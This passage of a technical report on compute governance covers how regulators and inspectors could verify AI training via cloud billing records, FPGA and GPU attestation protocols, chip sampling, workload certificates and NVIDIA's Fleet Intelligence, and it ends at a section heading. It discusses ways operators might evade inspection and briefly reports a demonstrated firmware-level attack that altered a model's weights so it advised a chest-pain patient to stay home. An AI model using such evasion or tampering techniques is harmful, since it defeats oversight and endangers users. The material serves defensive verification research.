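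Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, and that these providers verify their customers' identities and share records with one another or with a regulator. Most of the data already exists, but the sharing is only partly in place. They expect the main difficulty to be political, because the United States, the European Union and China would have to coordinate.

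Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method fails if the parallel parts can train almost independently. Ordinary training exchanges updates after nearly every step. Experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, using four servers with eight GPUs each, have reduced this traffic about 500-fold. Seferis and Fist argue that at frontier scale even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a large and regular flow of data.

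This argument depends heavily on where the regulator sets the limit for data exchange. Seferis and Fist propose calculating how much traffic ordinary training produces and setting the limit "a few orders of magnitude" lower. A 500-fold reduction is already close to three orders of magnitude, so the margin could be thin. Developers might also train specialised parts of a model separately and join them at the end, with almost no traffic before then. Seferis and Fist mention early research on this but note that nobody has shown it to work at the frontier.

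A patient developer could keep each job small and spread the training over years. Seferis and Fist therefore set the limit on operations per second so low that a frontier model would take at least three years to train without exceeding it. They argue that the model would be out of date by then.

For a run of 10^26 operations, this limit is about 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at the draft treaty's estimated speed per chip. It would probably cover many companies far from the frontier. Seferis and Fist accept some unnecessary inspections because they expect that few companies can afford frontier training.

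The method does not work well under a stricter treaty. With a threshold of 10^24 operations, the same calculation gives a limit of about ten H100s, and inspectors would have to investigate almost every serious customer. The argument about outdated models also assumes that the best models keep improving. A treaty that stopped progress would remove this reason to hurry, because a model trained in secret over three years could still be among the most capable in the world.

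Seferis and Fist argue for their method but have not tested it on real records. The method also starts from one customer's identity, so if a developer rents through several companies, the regulator has to find out who controls them, as banks do when they look for money laundering. Heavy data exchange between jobs from different companies would be a useful clue, but the published procedure doesn't include checking for it.

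Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that the defence also depends on every provider being able to tell which of its own jobs are training. It fails if customers can disguise those jobs.

A developer may also avoid cloud providers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the possibility that developers will spread their own hardware across many sites to escape rules meant for large data centres. Pooled cloud records would not cover these machines. An inspector would first have to find them, and then treat all of a developer's sites as a single cluster.

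## Inspecting accelerators rented from a cloud provider

A cloud provider is the obvious first inspector because it owns the accelerators it rents out, controls how software reaches them and can refuse customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates cutting off an account as highly feasible, because providers control their hardware physically and through management software. Providers could also slow a job while they investigate it, or withhold a large cluster until the developer proves it has notified the government of a planned training run.

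The tenant, however, has good reasons to keep its work secret. Its model weights or circuit designs may be worth far more than the rent, its data may include patients' records, and the provider may sell a competing product. What the tenant rents determines how much the provider can still find out.

### What the provider can see

A provider that follows Amazon's F1 procedure for FPGAs receives a readable netlist, generates the bitstream itself and loads it. The provider therefore has the complete circuit design before the chip runs it, though not the instructions that a programmable processor in that design would receive later.

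With a GPU in a virtual machine, the provider has no such file to approve in advance, but it does control the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual machines. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) points out that an engineer with access to the hypervisor can read the tenant's memory, and that tenants mostly rely on contracts to prevent this. The provider may know less about the firmware, because a tenant with a GPU to itself normally installs the driver. The driver supplies most of the GPU's firmware, so the tenant decides which of NVIDIA's signed releases the chip runs.

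A tenant that rents a whole server usually runs its own operating system directly on the machine, without the provider's hypervisor. The provider can still measure power and network traffic from outside, but it can't easily read the server's memory. It should also check the firmware before the next tenant arrives, since the last one had more opportunity to change it than a tenant running under a hypervisor would.

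Under confidential computing, the provider can't read the tenant's memory. But if the tenant shares the signed attestation report, the provider can be more certain which software is running than it could with an ordinary virtual machine.

| Arrangement | What the provider can read | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| FPGA design | The whole circuit, before loading | The circuit may be a processor whose program arrives later |
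| GPU in a virtual machine | Usage records and, technically, the tenant's memory | Contracts and privacy law |
| Whole server | Usage records, power, network traffic | The provider has no software of its own under the tenant's |
| GPU under confidential computing | Usage records, power, amount of network traffic, and the signed report if the tenant shares it | Encrypted memory |

### The conflict between screening and secrecy

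The conflict is sharpest for FPGAs, because the provider has to screen designs to protect its hardware, and a provider that can read a design can also copy it. Panoff, Ahmed and colleagues add in *A Tenant Side Compilation Solution for Cloud FPGA Deployment* that a dishonest provider could insert its own circuit to make the design fail at a critical moment.

The decryption that FPGA makers already build into their chips doesn't resolve the conflict. If the tenant compiles its design on the provider's servers, the provider can copy the source code and the keys there. If the tenant compiles on its own machines and sends the key to the rented FPGA, the provider controls the connection and could pose as the FPGA to obtain the key. If the tenant does keep the key secret, the provider has to load a design it hasn't checked.

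The two sides could pay an independent company to compile and inspect the design. Panoff and colleagues discuss a 2012 proposal by Eguro and Venkatesan that relies on a third party in this way. Both sides would then have to trust a company that sees the secrets of every customer.

The scheme in *Trusted Configuration in Cloud FPGAs*, which Panoff and colleagues call TruFPGA, replaces this company with isolated hardware. The provider's server compiles and scans the design inside Intel's SGX, a protected area of the processor that even the server's owner should not be able to look into. Both sides have to trust Intel's isolation and depend on the FPGA's maker, which supplies trusted shells and helps identify each chip by a circuit whose responses vary with tiny manufacturing differences. Panoff and colleagues say compiling takes 3.21 times as long as normal, so a 27-minute build would take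 nearly an hour and a half. They object that TruFPGA scans only the finished bitstream and not the earlier stages of the design.

### Checking the design on the tenant's computer

Panoff and colleagues' own protocol, DecryptStrapper and Dually Leveraged Deployment (DS+DLD), moves the check to the tenant's computer. The provider never receives a readable design, but it needs a guarantee that the tenant hasn't falsified the result. The protocol requires a security chip in the tenant's computer and a component called the DecryptStrapper, built permanently into the FPGA's hardware. It works as follows:

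1. The tenant starts its computer from a small system supplied by the provider, which can only compile and check designs. The tenant's security chip measures what runs and shuts the system down if anything unexpected appears. The provider verifies the chip's certificate with an authority that both sides trust.
2. The provider sends its design rules, encrypted so that only this system on this computer can read them. The DecryptStrapper sends the tenant a random session key, N, which the provider can't read.
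3. The tenant enters its source code. The system turns it into a bitstream, B, and applies the rules at four stages between the source and the finished file. It records the results as a list, R, of ones and zeros.
4. The system computes H = hash(B) and X = hash(R) ⊕ H, where ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. It encrypts X for the provider, and it encrypts B with H as the key. The tenant adds a second layer of encryption with N.
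5. The provider knows the results, R\*, that a harmless design should give. It calculates H\* = X ⊕ hash(R\*) and passes H\* and the encrypted bitstream to the DecryptStrapper.
6. The DecryptStrapper removes both layers, using N and H\*, and hashes the result. If the hash equals H\*, it loads the bitstream. Otherwise it alerts the provider.

Suppose hashes had only four bits, H = 0110, and the results of a harmless design hash to 1010. Then X = 1100, and the provider recovers 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110, the correct key. If the design breaks a rule and the hash of the results becomes 0011, X is 0101 and the provider gets 0101 ⊕ 1010 = 1111. This key turns the file into nonsense, so the chip doesn't load it. The tenant can't swap in another bitstream after the check either, because its hash would differ from H.

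The protocol fails if the tenant learns R\*, because the tenant could then calculate a passing X for any bitstream. The provider therefore includes some rules that a harmless design should break, so that the right answer isn't all ones. Panoff and colleagues concede that the computer's owner might discover the rules by tapping its internal connections or through side channels, and suggest that the provider require hardware that resists this. Even with such hardware, the provider relies on a security chip in a machine owned by a possible attacker.

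False alarms would also be hard to resolve. After a refusal, the provider knows only that some result differed from R\*, and it can't open the design to find out which. If the scanner wrongly flagged 2% of harmless designs, the provider would refuse them without being able to explain why.

Panoff and colleagues estimate that DS+DLD would be 1.06 to 3 times as fast as TruFPGA when compilation time is included. They calculated this from the speeds of individual cryptographic operations and did not time the complete protocol.

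### Encrypted deployment across FPGA makers

*Secure Aggregate Encryption with Identity-Based Authentication for Multi-Vendor FPGA Cloud Deployment* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEID, a system for sending an encrypted design to FPGAs from several makers.

Each maker runs its own key authority and gives every FPGA two secret keys, one to prove its identity and one for decryption. Designers register with the authority too. To deploy a design, the designer:

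1. compiles a version for each type of chip and encrypts all the versions with one new key;
2. prepares a short message for each maker, from which only the selected FPGAs can recover this key;
3. asks the target FPGA to prove its identity, and signs the design for that particular chip.

The FPGA decrypts and loads the design only after it has recovered the key, checked the signature and confirmed that nobody has altered the file. The cloud provider relays all the messages but never holds a key.

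The message is 384 bytes per maker, no matter how many FPGAs can open it. The designer adds up one public value for each selected FPGA and uses the sum in the encryption. The designer can later add an FPGA by adding its value to the sum, or exclude one by subtracting its value. Either change took about 5 microseconds in tests.

Designers have to trust the FPGA makers completely. A maker calculates its chips' decryption keys from a master secret, so anyone with that secret could read every design meant for those chips. The provider has to trust the designers, because SAEID's security goals cover secrecy, identity and tampering but not what a circuit does. A registered designer could submit a validly signed circuit containing thousands of ring oscillators. The procedure for excluding FPGAs would not help even after an attack, because Debnath and colleagues leave the withdrawal of a designer's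 credentials outside their design.

A scanner that needs only the raw bytes, such as BLADEI, could in principle run inside the FPGA between decryption and loading. It would have to be far more accurate than the current version, because nobody at the provider could review its alarms.

| Arrangement | Who can read the design | Who or what checks it | Whom the tenant has to trust | What the provider relies on |
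|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider builds the bitstream | Provider | Provider | Provider | Its own rules |
| Independent company | That company | That company | That company | That company |
| TruFPGA | Only the tenant | Program in isolated hardware | Intel and the FPGA's maker | Intel and the FPGA's maker |
| DS+DLD | Only the tenant | Provider's program on the tenant's computer | The DecryptStrapper and the certificate authority | The tenant's security chip, the certificate authority and secret rules |
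| SAEID | Designer and selected FPGAs | Nobody | The FPGA's maker | The designers' honesty |

### Proving which software a tenant deployed

A GPU tenant can use confidential computing to offer evidence of what it runs instead of access to its machines. Many tenants package each program with its libraries in a container and use Kubernetes to distribute the containers across their machines. A virtual machine downloads the container images only after it has started, so its launch measurement doesn't cover them.

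C8s, a product of Asad and colleagues' company Confidential.ai, closes this gap by adding either a list of hashes of the images that the machine may run or the tenant's public key to the files that the hardware measures at launch. If the key is added, the machine runs only images that the tenant has signed. A central service, which also runs in protected hardware, checks each machine's report and issues a certificate that lasts a few hours. The machine must pass the check again each time to renew it. Customers can verify all this without relying on the company that operates the machines.

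A regulator could use the same evidence without seeing the code. But with a signing key, the default where several customers share a platform, the evidence shows that the tenant approved whatever ran. Customers may want to know this, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the tenant. That regulator would need the list of hashes, or an auditor would have to hold the signing key.

Someone also has to establish what the image behind a hash does. An auditor whom the tenant trusts could read the source code and certify, for example, that an image only serves a fixed model. C8s includes a build system called Kettle, which compiles the code inside protected hardware and produces a signed record linking the source to the image's hash. The regulator would only have to compare the hash in the evidence with the one in the auditor's certificate. It would have to trust the auditor and the makers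 of the CPU and GPU, but not the tenant.

As with other lists of approved programs, this evidence would be weak if the image could run any script that arrived later. C8s does offer some control over the weights, because its central service can release the key to an encrypted model only to approved software. The list can also change, and the service publishes only the current and previous versions. Asad and colleagues leave a complete history to future work, so a regulator would have to collect the lists as they change.

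The evidence also doesn't cover machines that don't take part. A tenant could run approved containers on 900 GPUs and something else on another 100. The provider's billing records would include all 1,000, so the regulator should ask for those records as well as the evidence.

Asad and colleagues assume that whoever houses the machines will not attack the hardware physically. In a public cloud this is usually the provider, and a regulator has to consider that the provider might help the tenant. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a market where anonymous owners rent out their own machines, which makes the assumption even harder to defend. Each virtual machine gets its disk key only after attestation. It then repeats attestation about every 72 minutes, with the GPU's report enclosed in the CPU's.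 This should expose any change to the measured software that lasts longer than that interval, but not an owner who has extracted the signing keys from the hardware.

### What a provider can report without reading code

Providers already keep many records to bill their customers and maintain their machines. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which draws partly on interviews with providers, compares how easily a customer could falsify each kind:

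| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, address, payment details, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | Use of the chips' cores and memory bandwidth | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
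| Workload | Code, data, training settings | Normally not | Not applicable |

**Chip-hours.** Billing records are especially useful because they give an upper limit on the computation:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak speed × time

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so a customer who rents 1,000 of them for ten days can perform at most 1.7 × 10^24. The provider can therefore rule out a run of 10^25 operations on these chips without knowing anything about the code, but it cannot rule out a run of 10^24.

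**Network layout.** Large training runs need fast connections between thousands of chips, while a service that answers customers' questions can often run on many small groups of chips. The American order of 2023, since revoked, took this into account. According to Ansari, it required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth. About 50,000 H100 chips running at peak speed would reach the first threshold.

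**Power.** Training the BLOOM language model drew about 150 kilowatts on average. Ansari cautions that power readings alone can't distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often they would cause false alarms.

**Customer identity.** The other records are of little use if the provider doesn't know whose they are. A customer can give a false name or rent through another company. But few customers rent enough hardware for frontier training, so providers could examine each of them as thoroughly as banks examine high-risk clients. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests these checks could include intelligence reports on a company's ultimate owners. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold.

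The provider could then ask its largest customers to declare what they intend to run, and investigate if the records don't fit the declaration.

### The provider as a witness

Bills are good evidence partly because the customer would object to paying for hours it had not used, and the provider does not want to give hours away. This safeguard disappears if both want to hide a job. A provider may have reason to, because reporting a large customer could drive that customer to a competitor, perhaps in a country with looser rules.

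Many providers also have a stake in AI development. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* listed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Meta mainly supplied computing power to itself, so it had no outside customer to dispute its records. The proposed rules would therefore also cover a company's use of its own chips.

Even an honest provider sees only its own customers, so it has no records of privately owned data centres or of the parts of a job that a customer has placed with other providers.

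The regulator also needs a way to check the provider. Ansari concludes from the American order that governments can require cloud companies to report, but that nobody has tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if someone tried to deceive the regulator. The regulator could test them by comparing the provider's records with others, such as chip makers' sales figures, the electricity supplier's meter readings and the chips' signed reports. If a provider declared 10,000 GPUs and the sales figures showed 12,000, it would have to account for the other 2,000, and inspectors could visit the site to count them. The European Union already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy use and data traffic, but their owners and operators supply these figures themselves.

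Customers' records would also help, as long as the customer is independent of the provider. If a developer rents from its own subsidiary, the regulator has no independent second set of records and is in much the same position as if the developer ran the data centre itself.

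## Inspecting accelerators in the operator's own data centre

A company that runs models on its own accelerators controls the hardware as fully as a cloud provider does, but it is also the party under inspection. An outside inspector has to examine machines that a possible violator may have run for months or years.

### What ownership lets the operator do

Every message between the inspector and an accelerator passes through the host computer, whose software the operator could have altered. The inspector can still use the GPU's signed report, because the host doesn't have the GPU's key and so can't forge the signature. Unsigned readings, such as temperature or utilisation, are only as trustworthy as the host's software.

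The operator also decides when to update the firmware. Honest operators update it often, so a different firmware hash on a second visit is not suspicious in itself. But a dishonest operator could install an old release with a known weakness. Unless the chip blocks older versions, it would accept this release because the manufacturer's signature is genuine.

Servers also have a small computer beneath the operating system, called the baseboard management controller (BMC), which staff need for repairing machines remotely. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), the BMC can restart the server, open a remote console and install firmware, while the host's security tools monitor only the layer above. A cloud provider would normally deny tenants access to the BMC, but an operator has full use of the BMCs in its own servers.

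Physical access also lets the operator, for example, replace a memory chip on a card or move the card to another building. Confidential computing mostly isn't designed to withstand physical attacks.

Finally, the operator can leave chips off the list it gives the inspector, and no test of the declared chips would reveal this. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies make the chips, but a hidden data centre may be hard to find, and progress in distributed training could let many small sites work as one. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could check the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until destruction.

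### FPGAs without tenants

Some companies use FPGAs only for their own services, as Microsoft did with Brainwave. Such a company writes the source code, runs the design software, holds any encryption keys and loads the bitstream, so no outsider receives a netlist to screen before the bitstream is loaded. It also has less reason to run a scanner like FPGADefender, because it has no tenants to protect from one another and would pay for any damage itself.

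No manufacturer publishes a reference value for these bitstreams, so the inspector would have to rebuild each one from its source. This is manageable if the company loads the same design onto thousands of boards, because one review covers them all. Frequent updates create more work, because each release needs a new reference value.

The inspector also has to find out which configuration is loaded on the chip. Many FPGAs can output their current configuration through a maintenance port, but designers can switch this feature off to prevent copying. An inspection agreement could require the operator to leave it on. Otherwise, the inspector could watch the operator reload the approved bitstream, but this would erase the evidence of what the FPGA had run before.

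### An inspection in six steps

An on-site inspection of firmware could proceed as follows:

1. **Inventory.** The inspectors count the accelerators and record the identity of each. They should ask each chip for a signed answer to a challenge where it can give one, because anyone can print a false serial number on a label. They then compare the list with the manufacturer's sales records.
2. **Random selection.** Once the operator has signed the inventory, the inspectors draw a random sample. They watch the selected machines from then on, so that nobody can restart them or restore the approved firmware before the test.
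3. **Reading.** The inspectors obtain the firmware measurements with their own equipment.
4. **Comparison.** They compare the measurements with the reference values and investigate any mismatch, which may have an innocent cause such as a memory repair.
5. **Seals and cameras.** They seal the machines and install cameras to record any attempt to open or remove them.
6. **Repeat visit.** They return without much notice, check the seals and the inventory, and draw a new sample.

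Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they agreed to let inspectors in. The operator will worry about spying. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where representatives of the inspected country have accompanied inspectors for decades.

In the third step, the inspector should request a signed report from the running GPU before restarting the machine from a trusted disk. The request should include a fresh nonce so that the operator's host can safely pass the messages along. Restarting first would clear the firmware that the operator's driver had loaded onto the GPU, and the report would then describe only what the inspector's own driver had loaded.

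After saving the report, the inspector can switch the machine off and copy the card's flash memory with a separate reader. This gives an independent copy of the VBIOS, the part of the firmware stored on the card, but not of the firmware that came with the driver.

The signed report still depends on code inside the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might conceal its own alterations, because secure boot relies on the firmware to verify itself. They propose taking some chips apart layer by layer and using a microscope to scan the memory that holds the first boot code, which destroys the chips. At the $30,000 per H100 they assume, ten chips would cost $300,000 and 300 would cost $9 million. Inspecting a few chips should be enough to find a backdoor that the manufacturer built into every chip, but would probably miss one present in only a small number.

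The fourth step raises a similar problem if the inspector distrusts the manufacturer's reference values. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides could produce the values together by simulating a correct start-up in a protected environment that keeps the operator's code private.

### How many chips to check

Suppose a data centre has N chips, of which K have altered firmware, and the inspector tests n chips chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is

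1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that the whole sample comes from the unaltered chips.

In a sample of 300 from 10,000 chips, each altered chip has a 3% chance of selection. If 100 chips are altered, the chance that the sample includes none of them is roughly 0.97^100, or about 5%.

| Altered chips among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
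|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Whether 26% is good enough depends on what ten chips could compute. At the speed assumed in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, ten H100s would need more than three years to reach the prohibited 10^24 operations, while 100 would need just under four months. A sample of 300 is therefore a reasonable defence against the largest runs. It is much weaker against runs of 10^22 operations, which require approval under the draft and would take ten chips less than twelve days.

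Repeated visits raise the chance of detection if the alterations stay in place. Ten independent samples of 300 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten altered chips, but at one visit a month this would take most of a year. An operator who knew the dates could restore the approved firmware before each visit.

All these figures hold only if the readings are accurate. If an altered chip always returned the approved hash, the inspector could test all 10,000 and find nothing. If the reading exposed only half of the altered chips tested, the 95% in the first row would fall to 78%. The inventory must also be complete, because a chip missing from the list cannot be selected.

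A more basic limit is that NVIDIA's standard firmware runs any kernel, so an operator can train a forbidden model without altering the firmware. Sampling would be far more useful if the approved firmware recorded every job, because an operator would then have to change the firmware to hide one.

### Certificates for every job

Baker and colleagues outline a system of this kind. It relies on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware and an approved operating system. The manufacturer usually decides what to approve, but Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer this authority to an inspector. The chip also needs a private key that the operator can't read, and any tampering must at least leave traces that a random inspection could find.

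For each job, the approved software would carry out three steps:

1. It requires the operator to declare whether the job is training or inference, and where the model's weights and the data will be in memory.
2. It checks the declaration against the code and the data while the job runs. In training, for instance, the declared weights should take part in the regular exchanges in which chips combine their updates.
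3. It signs a workload certificate that links the result to the code and data behind it, such as a trained model to its training data.

In the second step, the software would have to follow data inside the cluster as well as watch what enters and leaves it, because an operator could encode the weights of a forbidden model in output that looks harmless. The software could either analyse the data or sign a log for the inspector to examine later in a protected environment.

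The operator might still withhold an inconvenient certificate. Baker and colleagues propose several ways to detect this:

- **Counting.** Each chip stores the number of certificates it has produced and reports the number with a signature. If the count is 412 and the operator presents 411, one is missing.
- **Continuous power.** The chip keeps its certificates in ordinary memory, along with a password that the inspector supplied at start-up. If the chip can still return the password, it has not lost power and should still have every certificate.
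- **Compute accounting.** Each certificate includes the computing time that the job used. The inspector adds up the times and compares the total with what the chips could have delivered.
- **Licensing.** The chip restricts its own functions unless it regularly receives confirmation that the inspector has its latest certificates.

For compute accounting, suppose an operator has 1,000 H100s and says they ran without a break for 30 days, which is 720,000 GPU-hours. If the certificates add up to 690,000, about 4% of the time is unexplained. At the draft treaty's speed, those 30,000 GPU-hours are enough for about 10^23 operations, roughly eleven times the level at which monitoring begins. The inspector would therefore also need an accurate record of idle time and repairs.

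None of these methods works if the operator can run the chip on other firmware for a few days, because that firmware would produce no certificates and leave the count unchanged. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that advances with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. Alternatives include a firmware update that makes secure boot impossible to switch off, challenges at random times that require a fast reply, and electricity meters outside the chip.

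An operator could also connect chips that lack the recording software to a cluster of chips that have it. To prevent this, each compliant chip would have to check the others before exchanging data with them, or the cluster's main processor would have to list every connected chip in the certificate.

### What the certificates still lack

A limited, open-source version of workload certificates already exists, according to Baker and colleagues, but they name four pieces of unfinished work for the full system:

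- a method for checking the code and finding the model and data in memory when the operator tries to disguise them;
- a method for checking that a scanned chip matches its published design;
- thoroughly tested, open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and protection against tampering;
- the adoption of these designs in leading AI chips.

The first of these is the hardest to judge. The certificate is supposed to prove what kind of job ran, but the software that signs it has the same difficulty interpreting unfamiliar code as an inspector does. If the operator can disguise training as inference, the chip will sign a false statement with a genuine key. A simpler certificate that recorded only hashes and computing time would avoid this problem, and inspectors could examine the code behind the hashes separately.

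Baker and colleagues also doubt the security of present chips. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. The security experts they interviewed often recommended a separate part of the chip devoted only to security, which leading AI chips lack. The experts also said that hardware companies rarely invite leading outside researchers to attack their products.

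Manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but usually not flaws in the silicon. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. They expect that operators will be able to get around the on-chip features without a major effort to prevent it, possibly including replacements on this scale. They acknowledge that existing features may turn out to be secure enough, but an agreement between rival states could hardly rely on that. They therefore also propose separate monitoring devices outside the chips.

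### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

A much simpler system for reporting on operators' chips is already in use. In December 2025, NVIDIA presented an optional service, which became Fleet Intelligence, to help operators monitor their own GPUs. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. Neoclouds may therefore inspect their tenants, but under export controls the government wants to check the neoclouds' own hardware.

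The aim is to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency. NVIDIA also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. The announcement came one day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to meet congressional committees. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that lawmakers were examining whether NVIDIA had done enough to keep its most advanced chips from reaching China.

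TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties will apply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that NVIDIA has not given a starting date or the method for checking location during audits.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each host. NVIDIA describes it as read-only and publishes its source code. The agent sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service and collects signed measurements from the GPU. Once a day or on demand, NVIDIA's attestation service compares these measurements with its reference values and returns a pass or a fail.

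| Information | Where it comes from | What it shows an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware integrity | Measurements signed by the GPU | The GPU is genuine and had approved firmware at the time of the check |
| Location group | The operator's own entry | Where the operator says the machine is |
| Location estimate | Delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers | Roughly where the machine is, perhaps which country |
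| Utilisation, power, temperature | Agent on the host | How busy the GPU was, if the operator has not falsified the readings |
| Driver and operating system versions | Agent on the host | Which versions the host reported |

The integrity check provides the strongest evidence because the GPU signs the result. But the service offers it only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. The service can monitor older Hopper chips such as the H100 but does not attest their firmware. Daily checks also leave the time between them uncovered.

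The location evidence is weaker. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains that the operator assigns machines to "compute zones", which can stand for data centres, states or countries. A false entry would put a machine in the wrong country on the dashboard. The delay measurement provides some check on this. According to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), NVIDIA expected the measurement to be about as precise as other internet-based location services.

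The delay before a machine replies can set an upper limit on its distance from the server. Signals travel through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the question, the round trip is at most about 2,000 kilometres, so the machine is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can add delay to make the machine seem farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. The reply must also depend on a key inside the GPU, because otherwise another computer could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

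**Coverage.** More than 100,000 data-centre GPUs already use the service, but one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite puts NVIDIA's shipments of such GPUs at nearly four million in 2023 alone. The operator enrols the machines itself, so an undeclared GPU would not appear. The service keeps data for 365 days by default, but the operator can change this period. A regulator would need to compare the enrolled machines with sales records and fix the retention period in advance.

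**Workloads.** Fleet Intelligence provides hardly any evidence of what a GPU computes, because its dashboard shows no program, model or purpose. The readings could still contradict a simple declaration, such as a claim by the operator that the GPU was idle. TecnoAndroid points out that a GPU's location doesn't reveal who uses it either, since a company can rent chips abroad without importing any. Separate American rules on remote access to chips, in force since 19 November 2026, address that problem.

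Some operators may refuse the software for political reasons. The Star reports that calls in the United States for location checks led China's cybersecurity regulator to question NVIDIA about possible backdoors. NVIDIA says its servers can't write data back to the chip and its GPUs have no kill switch. Publishing the agent's source code should help with such concerns, but it doesn't let outsiders examine the GPU's firmware or NVIDIA's servers.

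### Compromise beneath the operating system

The agent can report only what is visible from the host. In October 2026, NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium demonstrated why this may not be enough. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that an attacker who compromises the hardware and firmware around a model could change the model's behaviour without traditional security tools detecting it. In one test, a manipulated model advised a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

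The demonstrated attack generally requires network access to one of the components that manage a server, and certain protections must be switched off, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. NVIDIA said that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in drawing attention to such attacks because it sells products that protect servers and AI infrastructure, while NVIDIA has an interest in reassuring its customers.

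These conditions are a real obstacle for an outside attacker, but an operator already meets them because it runs the management components and chooses the security settings. The manipulation also changed the model's weights, which a GPU's firmware measurements do not cover. An inspector should therefore include the management controllers and network processors in the inventory, check their firmware separately and confirm that the memory protections are on.

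### Rented and operator-owned hardware compared

The evidence for each of the five claims depends on who controls the machines:

| | Rented from a cloud provider | In the operator's own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Who loads the configuration | Usually the provider for FPGAs; the provider and the tenant for GPUs | The operator |
| Who can alter it | The provider; the tenant within the limits of what it rents | The operator, through software, maintenance ports or physical access |
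| Who inspects | The provider, which may report to a regulator | A regulator, auditor or treaty body from outside |
| Claim 1: genuine chip of a known type | Yes | Yes, for declared chips that can prove their identity |
| Claim 2: known, unaltered configuration | Yes, where reference values exist and the signing keys are secure | At the time of the reading, for the chips in the sample, if the reading is truthful; between visits, only with further evidence |
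| Claim 3: no damage to hardware or spying on other tenants | Partly; FPGA scanners catch many known attacks | Rarely relevant, because there are usually no other tenants |
| Claim 4: workload of the declared kind | Not from the configuration alone; a fixed list of reviewed programs and weights would help | Not from the configuration alone; code review helps now, and workload certificates might later |
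| Claim 5: nothing else ran | No; billing records can limit the total for one provider's chips | No; this would need a complete count of chips and a complete record of their jobs |

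## Comparing the declared configuration with the running chip

Because a GPU with approved firmware can both train and serve models, an inspector who has verified the configuration still needs evidence from the hours when the chip was working. The available kinds of evidence differ most in who controls the sensor:

| Evidence | What it records | Who controls the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Software inventory | Programs and models running on a cluster | The cluster's operator |
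| Path attestation | The steps a program took and the kernels it launched | Software on the inspected machine |
| Telemetry | The GPU's own readings, such as power and memory use | The GPU takes the readings, but the host's software passes them on |
| Electrical trace | Current flowing into the GPU | The inspector, who needs physical access |
| Traffic fingerprints | Hashes of the data entering and leaving the data centre | Both sides, each watching the other's devices |

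### Inventories of running software

NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) explains why a fixed platform configuration doesn't show which programs the platform runs. NVIDIA's deployment tool for Kubernetes clusters fixes the exact versions of the drivers and other platform software, but the teams using the platform change their own programs independently. They may also refer to a container image by a tag such as "latest", which can later point to a different image, so two machines can run different code under the same name.

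The tool now includes k8s-aibom, Google's open-source program that watches Kubernetes and lists the components of each AI workload it recognises, including the workload type, serving software, model and container image. In NVIDIA's tests it used about 0.2% of one processor core, which is little enough to run it everywhere.

The program is meant for operators who want to know what they are running. It covers only supported workload types with a recognisable sign of AI, and the operator chooses which sections of the cluster produce records. A job started outside Kubernetes would presumably not appear. An inspector should treat the inventory as a detailed declaration, ask for the hash of every image, and check the list against evidence that the operator can't edit.

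### Attesting the path a program takes

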